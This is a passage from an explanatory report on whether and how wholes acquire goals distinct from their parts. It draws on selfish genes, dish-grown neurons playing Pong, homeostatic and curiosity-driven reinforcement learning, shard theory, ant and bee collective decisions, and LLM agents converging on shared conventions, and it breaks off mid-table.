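It's much less clear that they gained a goal. A cluster sinks like a pebble and doesn't change course when something blocks it. The best candidate for a goal is size, because clusters of a given strain grow to a similar size and then stop. If we broke one up, the pieces would grow back to about that size. But a cluster breaks when the strain between its cells exceeds the strength of their bonds, and like the ball in the bowl, rather than the torpedo, that could limit its size without anything inside it responding to how large it is.

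We could test this by weakening the bonds and seeing whether the cells do anything to restore the usual size. The acetate treatment comes closest to this. More cells died, offspring became relatively smaller, and nothing seems to have compensated. However, the treatment lasted only four hours, and the experimenters weren't looking for compensation.

So the snowflakes are unified in an unusually clear way, since their cells are clonal and have traits that serve the cluster's reproduction, but so far they have shown no sign of a goal in the behavioural sense. Aligning the components seems to be a separate step from giving the whole a goal. The experimenters also chose what to select for, as the programmers did with the simulated flag, but they specified only fast sinking and not the form the yeast should take.

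### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Even a body grown from one cell can contain conflict, because its genes don't all reach the next generation in the same way. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) define these elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this has no benefit for the organism or harms it. According to *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026), biologists once thought these elements were oddities but now know they are widespread across the tree of life.

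Okasha gives the example of a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Half of a normal male's sperm carry his X chromosome and half carry his Y. Genes on one variant of the X disrupt the development of sperm with a Y, so males with that variant produce none. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X, and a male with the variant has only 70, all of which inherit it. The variant can spread even though males with it have fewer offspring and pass on fewer copies of most of their other genes.

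"Selfish" is a metaphor here. A gene doesn't try another route when something blocks it, so by the behavioural definition it isn't an agent and has no goals. The conflict is between the effects that selection favours in different genes.

### The parliament of genes

Although these elements are common, animals still behave roughly as if they were maximising their own fitness. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that this is because the rest of the genome suppresses the elements, and he called the genome a "parliament of genes". He used the word "cabal" for the few genes that benefit when a trait moves away from what is best for the organism. Such a change harms most other genes, so selection favours mutations among them that switch the harmful gene off.

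*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this contest. An animal might normally have 100 offspring and pass each of its gene variants to 50 of them. A selfish variant changes some trait, which reduces the total to 80 offspring, but 64 of them inherit the variant. It therefore spreads, while genes elsewhere in the genome reach only 40 offspring.

Now suppose another gene can switch the selfish one off, but doing so reduces the animal's offspring by 5. An animal with both genes has 95 offspring. The suppressor reaches 47.5 of them on average instead of 40, so it spreads. The selfish gene then also reaches 47.5, fewer than the 50 it would reach if it were not selfish, so it eventually disappears. In general, a suppressor spreads whenever it reduces the organism's offspring by less than the selfish gene does.

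A selfish gene that reduced the animal's offspring by only 3 would escape suppression, because suppressing it would reduce them by more. Such a gene does little harm, but mutants that distort the trait more will often reach more offspring and replace it, until the harm is so large that suppression leaves the animal with more offspring. Scott and West conclude that selfish genes tend to evolve towards their own suppression.

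New selfish genes keep appearing, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. If a fraction θ of the genome belongs to the cabal, and an unsuppressed gene distorts the trait by k, the average is approximately

k × θ / (1 − θ),

assuming that new selfish genes and new suppressors are equally likely to arise at any one gene that could produce them. In women, the genes that would gain from having more daughters than sons make up about 4 per cent of the genome. That gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent of k. Making the genome larger or the mutation rate higher doesn't change the result, because both sides then produce new mutations faster.

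Some evidence suggests that real genomes work this way. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression. Suppressors have evolved in laboratory populations of two fruit fly species with a selfish X chromosome. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios, because they separate selfish genes from their suppressors.

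The argument has limits, some of which Scott and West point out. They claim only that large distortions should be unusual, and their result requires that suppressing a gene barely reduces the organism's fitness, which seems to be true when a cell only has to destroy the gene's messages. The model leaves out genes that gain without distorting a trait, such as one that disables rival sperm but leaves the sex ratio unchanged. It explains how organisms keep their adaptations, but not how those adaptations arose. *Ancient gene drives* reports that some genes that bias their own transmission have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

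### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Cancers show that bodies don't suppress every cheating cell, but a tumour usually dies with its host. A few tumours outlive their hosts because their living cells move into other animals. Dogs pass on a venereal tumour during mating, and Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours when they bite each other. The cells of the dog tumour all descend from a single animal that lived thousands of years ago.

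These cells have escaped both main safeguards. They don't need to get into an egg or sperm, so selection on them continues from one host to the next, and they aren't close relatives of the animals they live in, so by Hamilton's rule selection doesn't favour helping their hosts. The parliament of genes doesn't restrain them either, because all the genes in a tumour cell spread together, whereas most of the genes that share a cell with a selfish X chromosome lose from what it does. Hosts can still evolve defences, as they can against any parasite.

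Levin's idea that cells become cancerous when they lose their electrical connections might explain how such a tumour begins, while selection explains why this one has survived. The tumour cells might still pursue the same chemical conditions as before, so they needn't have new goals in the behavioural sense, even though their lineage's survival no longer depends on one dog.

### Goals that don't track reproduction

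Selection explains well why the parts of an animal's body mostly don't work against it, and why the animal has eyes, fur or a taste for sugar. It explains less well what a particular animal will pursue, because a behaviour's goal can differ from the benefit that made it evolve. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day so that the light around them stays roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lights. The evolutionary benefit probably comes from something correlated with light levels, such as avoiding predators. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, we would still expect the plankton to follow the light.

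For the plankton, the goal and the benefit are still closely connected, and selection favoured the behaviour because of that connection. But selection can hardly have favoured a preference for one novel over another, because people have been writing for only about five thousand years, and for most of that time few could read. It may have favoured curiosity or an interest in other people's lives. Either could make someone want to read, but neither determines which book they will want.

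Even if all of a reader's cells and genes were perfectly aligned, we couldn't predict from that which novels the reader would love. Identical twins have the same evolutionary history and almost exactly the same genes, yet one may love a novel that the other can't finish. Most of that difference must have arisen during their lives.

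## How learning produces wants that no cell has

The twins' different tastes in novels presumably come largely from learning. Neurons do most of an animal's learning, yet a neuron's own goals are narrow. Apart from staying alive, it mainly adjusts its sensitivity to keep its average firing rate near a setpoint. To see how such cells could acquire other goals, we can start with neurons that learn in a dish.

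### Neurons that improved at Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to intercept a ball. They grew a layer of cells on a chip that can record and stimulate electrical activity, using either about 800,000 cells from the brains of mouse embryos or about a million human cells made from stem cells.

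Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and frequency depended on where the ball was. Firing in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues chose this feedback because of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. It implies that a living system will act to make its input more predictable. If so, the neurons should learn to hit the ball, since a miss leads to unpredictable input. To test this, the experimenters compared the average number of hits per rally in the first 5 minutes of a session with the average in the last 15.

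| What controlled the paddle | Cultures, chips or simulations | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 9 | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 11 | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons with no input from the game | 20 | 42 | No |
| Chips without cells | 6 | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 3 | 38 | No |

The paper reports the improvement as t-values of 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. Dividing these by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average improvement of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the change from session to session. The improvement was therefore fairly consistent, though not necessarily large. The human cultures began worse than the controls, so some of their improvement was catching up, but both kinds of culture ended ahead of every control group.

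The reported p-value for the human cells matches what we would get if we treated all 138 sessions as independent. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, some received silence after a miss, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing and carrying on. Only the cultures that received the usual pulses improved during a session, but those that received silence still had longer rallies than those with no feedback. Nothing suggested that the learning lasted between sessions, as the cultures seemed to start again each time.

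### Whether the neurons wanted to hit the ball

The programmers decided which firing moved the paddle and made unpredictable pulses follow a miss. The theory predicts that the neurons would have learned to miss if those pulses had followed a hit instead. So even if the culture acquired a goal, the goal's content came from outside it, like the striped flag in the simulated tissue.

The neurons may also have improved without preferring predictable input. Rapid, regular pulses can strengthen connections between neurons, and irregular ones might disrupt them. Firing patterns that led to hits would then become more common, much as Hebb's rule strengthens whatever a network is already doing. Kagan and colleagues mention this possibility. They also found that silence disordered the firing more than the unpredictable pulses did, although silence produced less learning. They call their support for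 the free energy principle inconclusive.

It would help to add a control in which the experimenters give one culture the feedback produced by another culture's activity, so that both receive the same pulses but only one controls them. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game among the experiments still to do.

*Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi, 2024) reports that a gel without any cells also got better at Pong over time. Charged particles in the gel gather quickly where a current stimulates it and disperse slowly afterwards, so the gel retains a trace of where the ball has been. Improvement at Pong is therefore poor evidence of a want. The comparison of feedback types is better evidence, because the neurons received the ball's position in all three conditions but improved in only one.

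Much of the criticism concerned the language. Thirty researchers objected to the paper's claims in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had defined "sentience" as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and had meant the word to be deflationary. They accepted that they had omitted some relevant earlier work. In one such line of research, reviewed in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, neurons learned to keep a simulated aircraft level. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022), liked the experiment but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit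 responses".

Independent replication is still limited. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with artificial learners, but it comes from the same group and uses the same system. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, published in 2026, analyses recordings from 24 of the group's cultures to find out why some learned and others didn't.

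The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from a study of different tissue and a different task. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained small clumps of mouse brain tissue to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. According to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, training signals chosen by a reinforcement learning program worked better for most clumps than random signals or none. The clumps reached a proficiency above 45 per cent with continuous training, compared with about 23 per cent with training in cycles. Here too, the definition of success came from outside the tissue. The clumps have yet to show long-term memory, according to *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* in Science News. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a 2026 review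 of the wider field, lists reproducibility among the field's unsolved problems.

The experiments make it plausible that neurons will adapt to almost any feedback they can detect. That makes them well suited to building wants, but we still need to know what plays the experimenter's part in an animal.

### Rewards that come from the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that the body does this by rewarding whatever brings it closer to its setpoints. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains their idea geometrically. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or energy, is one dimension of a space. The body's current state is a point in that space, and its drive, D, is the distance from there to the setpoint. The reward for an action is the amount by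 which it reduces this distance:

reward = D before − D after.

For example, suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy and 8 units short of water. If we use ordinary distance, its drive is √(6² + 8²) = 10. A drink that restores 2 units of water reduces the drive to about 8.49, which is a reward of 1.51. The next three identical drinks bring rewards of 1.27, 0.89 and 0.32, because the value of a drink depends on what the body lacks. A fifth would take the animal past its setpoint for water and bring a reward of −0.32.

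Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which seeks these rewards is also keeping its body stable. Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive at later steps, and let γ be the discount factor, which is less than 1. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its future distances from the setpoint small. Without discounting, the intermediate terms would cancel, and an animal could stay parched for a week without losing any reward as long as it drank at the end.

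*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the taste of salt, which produces a different response in the brain's dopamine system when the body is short of sodium. The view that the whole's goal is a function of the parts' goals fits needs like this well, since the drive is calculated directly from the setpoints, but it fits a desire for books less well, since no setpoint relates to books.

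### How a book acquires value

Learning can connect the two. Suppose a parent brings out a picture book every evening, sits down beside a child, and then gives the child warm milk, which brings a reward of 1. The child's brain estimates the value of each event as the reward it brings plus 0.9 times the value of the next event. This is a simple way to learn the discounted sum of future rewards that, as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains, a reinforcement learner tries to maximise. If one experience is enough to correct each estimate, the values change as follows:

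| After evening | Book appears | Parent sits down | Milk arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The book comes two steps before the milk, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If the parent forgot the book one evening, the child might now look for it and try another shelf if it wasn't in its usual place. By the behavioural definition, the child would have a goal about a book.

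None of the mathematical models of combined agents could produce a goal about a new subject. This model can, because the learner perceives things that its components have no goals about, and learns to value them because of what tends to follow. If the parent had brought out a toy drum every evening, the same child with the same setpoints would want the drum.

However, the value depends on the milk. If the parent keeps reading but stops bringing milk, the estimates fall in the order in which they rose:

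| After evening | Book appears | Parent sits down | The usual time for milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slower learning would spread this decline over more evenings, but the values would still end at zero. Yet many people still love reading decades after they last had warm milk with a story. Other rewards, such as a parent's attention or a teacher's praise, could have replaced the milk. But value also shrinks with distance from the reward. If each step multiplies value by 0.9, an event 20 steps before a reward of 1 is worth about 0.12, and an event 50 steps before it is worth about 0.005. If novels mattered only because they eventually led to food or warmth, few people would finish a long one.

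### When information is the reward

Some animals seem to value information even when they can't use it. In *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons* (2010), Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. The first led to food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. The second led to food 50 per cent of the time, but its light did not signal whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them 60 per cent less food and they couldn't use the information.

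Similarly, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin found in 2015 that thirsty monkeys would give up some water to learn the result of a gamble early. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Daniel Bennett and colleagues report that people gave up money for early information about a lottery whose outcome they couldn't change.

These experiments don't prove that information is rewarding in itself. The pigeons may have been attracted to the one light that always meant food, and a monkey that knows water is coming can enjoy looking forward to it. In both cases, the information would still get its value from the food or water it predicts. But a reader's interest in fictional people is hard to explain this way, because nothing the reader learns about them predicts food or water.

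Researchers have built artificial learners that are curious from the start. The robot in *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* had no external task and acquired skills by exploring. The agents in *CURIOUS* (2018) choose their own goals and favour those on which they are making progress. Progress is a better reward than surprise, because a learner rewarded for surprise could watch the static on a broken television forever. For example, if a learner's prediction error on one activity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. If its error on the static stays at 0.9, its progress there is zero. Progress is also zero on anything the learner has already mastered.

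This kind of reward doesn't depend on a bodily setpoint, so an interest in novels needn't fade when the milk stops. It also doesn't determine what a person will be interested in. A Russian novel offers little progress to someone who can't read Russian, and a detective story offers less to someone who already knows the culprit. Two equally curious people will therefore want different books if they know different things. But curiosity can't be the whole explanation, because people reread their favourite novels.

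Curiosity is in some tension with the theory behind the Pong experiment. If neurons only made a brain seek predictable input, a reader would do best to keep rereading the same page. Supporters of active inference reply that agents act to reduce the surprise they expect in future, and that finding things out now can help with this. That may be right, but a theory that predicts both avoiding and seeking surprise has to specify when each will happen.

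### One learner for each need

An animal with several needs could have one learner for all of them or a separate learner for each. Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared these two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) and *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023). Their simulated agents moved around a grid where different places supplied different resources. Each agent had to keep several internal quantities near their setpoints while those quantities ran down.

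The single learner received one reward that combined all the needs. The modular agent had a separate learner for each need, rewarded only for that need. Each learner scored every possible move, and the agent made the move with the highest total score.

Suppose food lies to the left and water to the right. The food learner gives "left" a score of 3 and "right" a score of 0, while the water learner gives them 0 and 2. The agent goes left, since 3 is more than 2. After it eats, the food learner's score for "left" falls to 1, so the agent goes right.

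The modular agents reached their setpoints faster and coped better when the environment changed, and they kept this advantage as the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues give two reasons. As one need is met and another becomes urgent, the agent keeps visiting different places, so it explores without being programmed to. Each learner also has a simpler problem, because it can ignore whatever doesn't affect its own need. If the water moves, for instance, the food learner has little to relearn.

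No learner received a reward for exploring, so the whole again does something that none of its parts aims at. The mismatch is smaller than in the case of the child's wish for a book, because the agent explores as a side effect of pursuing food and water and has no goal about a new subject.

The result also qualifies the argument that components should keep making contracts until they act like a single maximiser. A single maximiser might do best once it knows everything relevant, but separate learners may learn to behave well sooner.

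Separate learners have their own weaknesses. Suppose an animal stands at a fork where one path leads to food, the other leads to water, and taking either rules out the other. Each is worth 10 now, or 9 after a moment's delay. Adding the two learners' scores gives 10 + 0 = 10 for the food path and 0 + 10 = 10 for the water path. Waiting gets 9 + 9 = 18, because each learner scores it as if the animal will take that learner's path next. So the animal keeps waiting. The agents on the grid could always turn back, which presumably made such mistakes less serious.

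*CURIOUS* uses one network for all its goals because what it learns about one goal can help with a similar one. But such a network is more likely to forget, so neither design is better for every task, and these simulations don't show which one brains use.

### Innate drives and a brain that learns

Two theories of how people acquire values come from AI alignment research, where some researchers study people to work out how trained AI systems might acquire goals. In the first, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, learns everything during the animal's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that evolution built in. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* argues that this smaller system supplies the brain's reward function, and that all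 human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from it directly or indirectly.

The smaller system can't understand a novel, but Byrnes proposes a way it could still reward someone for thinking about one. Parts of the larger system learn to predict the smaller system's reactions. Suppose a child has an innate reaction to a laughing face. When the child's parents laugh over a story, the reaction occurs, and the child's brain learns which thoughts came just before. Later, thinking of the story triggers a prediction of the same reaction, which makes the thought appealing. The innate circuit only has to detect something simple, such as a face or a sound, and learning connects the reaction to the story.

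This resembles the example of the child with the milk, except that the innate rewards can include social rewards and curiosity as well as bodily rewards. It is therefore easier to explain with this theory why an adult still reads.

The main objection is that the theory is hard to test, because nobody has a full list of innate rewards. Whatever a person turns out to want, we can suppose that some unlisted reward explains it. Some critics also think the theory puts too much weight on innate drives, because people learn many of their values through language and social pressure. Byrnes can reply that people wouldn't care about social pressure without an innate reason to, but we would also need the full list to test that reply.

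Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a neuroscientist who had proposed something similar in 2016, calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. But no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the theory's claim about desires. Researchers could test it by silencing a particular innate reaction in young animals and checking whether they fail to acquire the wants that supposedly depend on it, while learning other things normally.

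### Values that form around what came before reward

The other theory, shard theory, is by Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They think a person's values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Seeing the smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are involved.

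On this theory, reward shapes what people want, but it isn't the thing they want. The person in the example ends up caring about the friend. Similarly, the child who got milk with a story could end up caring about stories, because the thought "get the book" was active when the milk arrived.

Whether such a value can outlast the milk depends on how the brain learns. Under one simple rule, each reward strengthens the thoughts that preceded it in proportion to the reward's size. An evening without milk changes nothing, so the child's interest in the book remains. Under another rule, the brain compares the reward with what it expected, so an evening without milk is a disappointment and the interest weakens, as in the table above. Much of the evidence on dopamine favours the second rule, so shard theory needs another explanation for how old values last. One possibility is that a value affects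 which experiences a person has next. A child who likes stories will seek out more of them and find other rewards in them, such as suspense or something to talk about with friends.

In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research on human learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits conditioning fairly well. The main objection is that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which can make value learning less local. For example, someone who decides to become a better-read person may start to value many books at once, without a reward for each. One reply is that the decision could come from an existing shard, but then the theory has to explain how one shard can change so many others. Another common criticism is that the theory needs a better account of genes, since people's values are partly heritable.

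In a 2023 AXRP interview, the interviewer asked Pope about the theory's assumption that we should study how people develop values in order to understand AI. In the clearest test so far, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and several colleagues studied an artificial network instead of people. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing the activity of those channels.

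This fits the idea that reward produces several goals, each active in certain contexts, even if the trainers intended only one. It is weak evidence about people, because their brains differ from this network in many ways. There seems to be no comparable test on people or animals from 2025 or 2026.

The two theories are largely compatible, since Byrnes mostly addresses where reward comes from and shard theory mostly addresses the values that reward produces. Someone could accept both that evolution built in the reward for a friend's smile and that the resulting value is about the friend.

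### Which parts of the want come from the cells

Suppose a woman wants to read the last novel in a series. To find out where that want comes from, we can ask what would have to be different for her to want something else.

If her body's setpoints were different, so that she needed slightly more salt or preferred a warmer room, she might take a break sooner, but she would come back to the same book. Changing her innate rewards would matter more. With less curiosity or less interest in other people, she might not read novels at all. These rewards depend on circuits of neurons that grew under the influence of her genes, so her cells help to explain why, and how strongly, this kind of activity appeals to her. Her cells also explain why she can learn to want things at all, because her neurons change their connections in response to experience.

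But none of this explains why she wants this particular novel. To want it, she had to learn the language and find and enjoy the earlier books, and someone had to write the last one. If she had grown up with the same genes in a place without that series, she would want something else, though her cells would have the same kinds of goals, with roughly the same setpoints.

Her brain does store the want, in the strengths of the connections between her neurons. Someone who could read those connections might work out which novel she was after, just as Turner and colleagues found where their network represented the cheese. The view that a whole's goal comes from how its parts interact is therefore right about where the want is now, but the view that selection or learning sets the goal better explains how the connections came to be that way. As with the actor and the critic, a list of what each part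 seeks would leave out both the connections and how they formed.

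## Ants and AI agents tested alone and in groups

Biologists can offer a lone ant and a whole colony the same choice of nests and compare the results. Researchers can do something similar with AI agents. They can't do it with a neuron and a person, because a neuron can't be given a choice like which novel to read.

### A decoy that sways ants but not colonies

A colony of *Temnothorax* ants can have 50 to 200 members. When something damages their nest, scouts look for a new one and the whole colony moves. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated ants and whole colonies a difficult choice between two nests, with or without an unattractive third nest. Isolated ants switched their preference between the first two nests depending on their experience of the third, but colonies did not.

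Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an earlier experiment, on colonies only, that shows how such a decoy might work. Nest A was dark, which suggests thick walls, but its entrance was large and hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split about equally between them. The experimenters then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter. B looks better next to a nest that is worse in the same way. Honeybees and hummingbirds make this kind of mistake when they choose between sources of nectar, but the ant colonies didn't. With only 26 colonies, though, the split could easily move by ten percentage points through chance alone, so the experiment might have missed a small effect.

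Adding a third nest can't change which of the first two a utility maximiser prefers, so by this test the colony behaves more like a utility maximiser than its individual ants do. Majority voting can have the opposite effect, since voters who each have consistent preferences can form a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### How a colony chooses when few ants compare

A colony could resist decoys if most of its ants never compared nests. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a colony moves to a new nest. A scout that finds a suitable nest leads a nestmate to it. The recruit inspects the nest for itself and may then recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better nests, so those nests fill faster. Once the number of ants inside reaches a threshold, which biologists call a quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time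 and start carrying them, which is much quicker.

Suppose two ants find a good nest and two others find a poor one. The number in the good nest doubles every 10 minutes, the number in the poor nest doubles every 20 minutes, and the quorum is 16 ants. The good nest reaches the quorum after 30 minutes, when the poor nest has only five or six ants. The colony has chosen the better nest even if no ant has visited both. A third nest that attracts few recruits would barely affect the result, but a lone ant that visited all three nests could be misled by comparing them.

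Some ants visit more than one nest, but they may not need to compare them. In tests at the University of Bristol, rock ants could move to a poor nest nearby or a better one further away. Of the ants that visited the near nest first, 41 per cent later switched to the far one, while only 3 per cent of those that visited the far nest first switched to the near one. If 80 of 100 scouts find the near nest first, about 33 of them then switch to the far nest and at most one scout switches back, so the far nest ends up with about 52 scouts. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* shows that ants could produce this kind of result if each ant stayed at a nest that met its standard and otherwise kept looking. An ant following this rule doesn't need to remember how good the last nest was.

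### When more options make the choice faster

If lone ants compare nests and colonies mostly don't, offering a second nest should slow down lone ants but not colonies. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested this with *Temnothorax rugatulus* in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. They destroyed the ants' home, offered a good nest, a poor nest or both, and timed how long each lone ant or colony took to move the brood. The nests differed only in entrance size.

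Researchers compared two models of how vertebrates make decisions. In the tug-of-war model, evidence for one option counts against the other, so choosing between two options takes longer than accepting a single one. In the sequential choice model, evidence for each option builds up separately, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen.

If a colony moves to whichever nest it accepts first, having a second nest to choose from shortens the average time it takes to decide. Suppose a colony is equally likely to take 60 or 100 minutes to accept a nest, an average of 80. With two such nests, it takes 100 minutes only when both would take that long, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average drops to 70.

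| Two nests on offer, compared with one | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| All choices | Slower | Faster |
| When they chose the good nest | Slower | No clear difference |
| When they chose the poor nest | No clear difference | Faster |

The tug-of-war model fit the lone ants better, while the race model fit the colonies better. The race model also explains why colonies were especially quick when they chose the poor nest, since a poor nest can win only when the colony happens to accept it unusually fast.

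The lone ants chose the poor nest about 16 per cent of the time and the colonies about 18 per cent, which is nearly the same. Of the studies in this report, this one comes closest to measuring a goal in the same way at both levels. The ants and the colony both want a small entrance, but they decide in different ways.

### Whether the colony chooses better

Lone ants become much worse at picking a good nest when the choice grows from one good and one poor nest to four of each, but colonies don't. Colonies also use their time more sensibly. According to *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, lone ants take longer to move when two nests are more similar, even though choosing the worse one then does little harm. Colonies decide faster when the nests are more similar.

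Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies chose better than lone ants when two nests differed slightly, but worse when they differed greatly. On the easiest choices, lone ants were right 90 per cent of the time, while colonies never did better than 80 per cent, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds*. Recruitment can explain both results. It turns a small difference between nests into a large difference in the number of ants at each, but it can also lead a colony to choose the worse nest if the first scouts happen to find that one and fill it quickly. A lone ant can't be misled by other ants, so it can do better when the difference is easy to see.

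The 2026 paper *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* still summarises the differences between ants and colonies in much the same way.

Testing an ant alone puts it in an unusual situation, because these ants rarely make decisions away from their colony. An isolated ant also visits more nests before it decides than a scout in a colony, which usually assesses only one or a few. So to predict a colony's choice, we need to know how its ants behave with nestmates, rather than add up the choices they would make alone.

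### Honeybees that stop each other's dances

Members of a group can also interfere with each other. Honeybees recruit others by dancing, and a bee can use a "stop signal" to discourage another bee from recruiting. *A Simple Threshold Rule* explains that foraging bees that have noticed danger at a food source direct these signals at bees recruiting to it. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik note evidence that when honeybees choose a nest, scouts for one site similarly make recruiters for a rival site less effective.

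Silencing rivals can break a deadlock between equally good sites. Suppose 12 scouts are dancing for one site and 8 for another. In each round, every scout has a one in four chance of silencing a rival. For simplicity, no new scouts join, and no two scouts silence the same rival.

| | Scouts for the first site | Scouts for the second site |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 |
| After one round | 10 | 5 |
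| After two rounds | 8.75 | 2.5 |

These numbers are averages. The larger side silences more rivals and loses fewer of its own scouts, so its lead grows from 3:2 to more than 3:1. A majority vote would choose the same site but leave eight scouts recruiting for the other one, which would be a problem because a swarm needs to stay together.

The sites are equally good, so the scouts' standards for a nest can't explain which one wins. The outcome depends on the early numbers and the signals. This supports the view that the interaction between the parts matters, though only for a choice between two options the scouts value equally.

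Inhibition could also slow the decision by making rival sites compete directly. The ant colonies showed no such delay, so if *Temnothorax rugatulus* uses similar signals, their effect was too weak to cancel the advantage of assessing several nests at once.

### Language models that agree on a name

The group of ants removed a bias that its members had alone, but a group of language models can acquire a bias that its members don't seem to have. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of the same model play a naming game. Most runs had 24 agents and ten letters. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

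Each agent could see only its own last five games, including its partners' choices and the points it had earned. Its instructions were to maximise its own points, and they didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Even so, every population came to agree on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

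Some letters won more often than others, and the agents' existing preferences explain this only in some cases. When the agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, nearly all of them chose A first, and the population settled on it. But when the experimenters tested agents with no memory on a list of ten letters without A, the agents using two of the four models showed no significant preference, and populations of agents using those models still favoured particular letters.

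### How an even start becomes a lean

To find out where the bias came from, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured which letter the model Llama 3.1 chose after each history of play. In 10,000 first games, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from 50 per cent.

In the second game, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a failure. Averaged over the four possible histories, they chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, still not significantly different from half.

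In the third game, the agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time on average over the eight most likely histories. An agent that treated the letters alike would average 50 per cent over each history and its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places, because it would play M after one exactly as often as it played Q after the other.

| First two games | Plays M | Plays M after the mirror-image history | Average |
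|---|---|---|---|
| Failed with Q, then failed with M | 54.9% | 84.8% | 69.9% |
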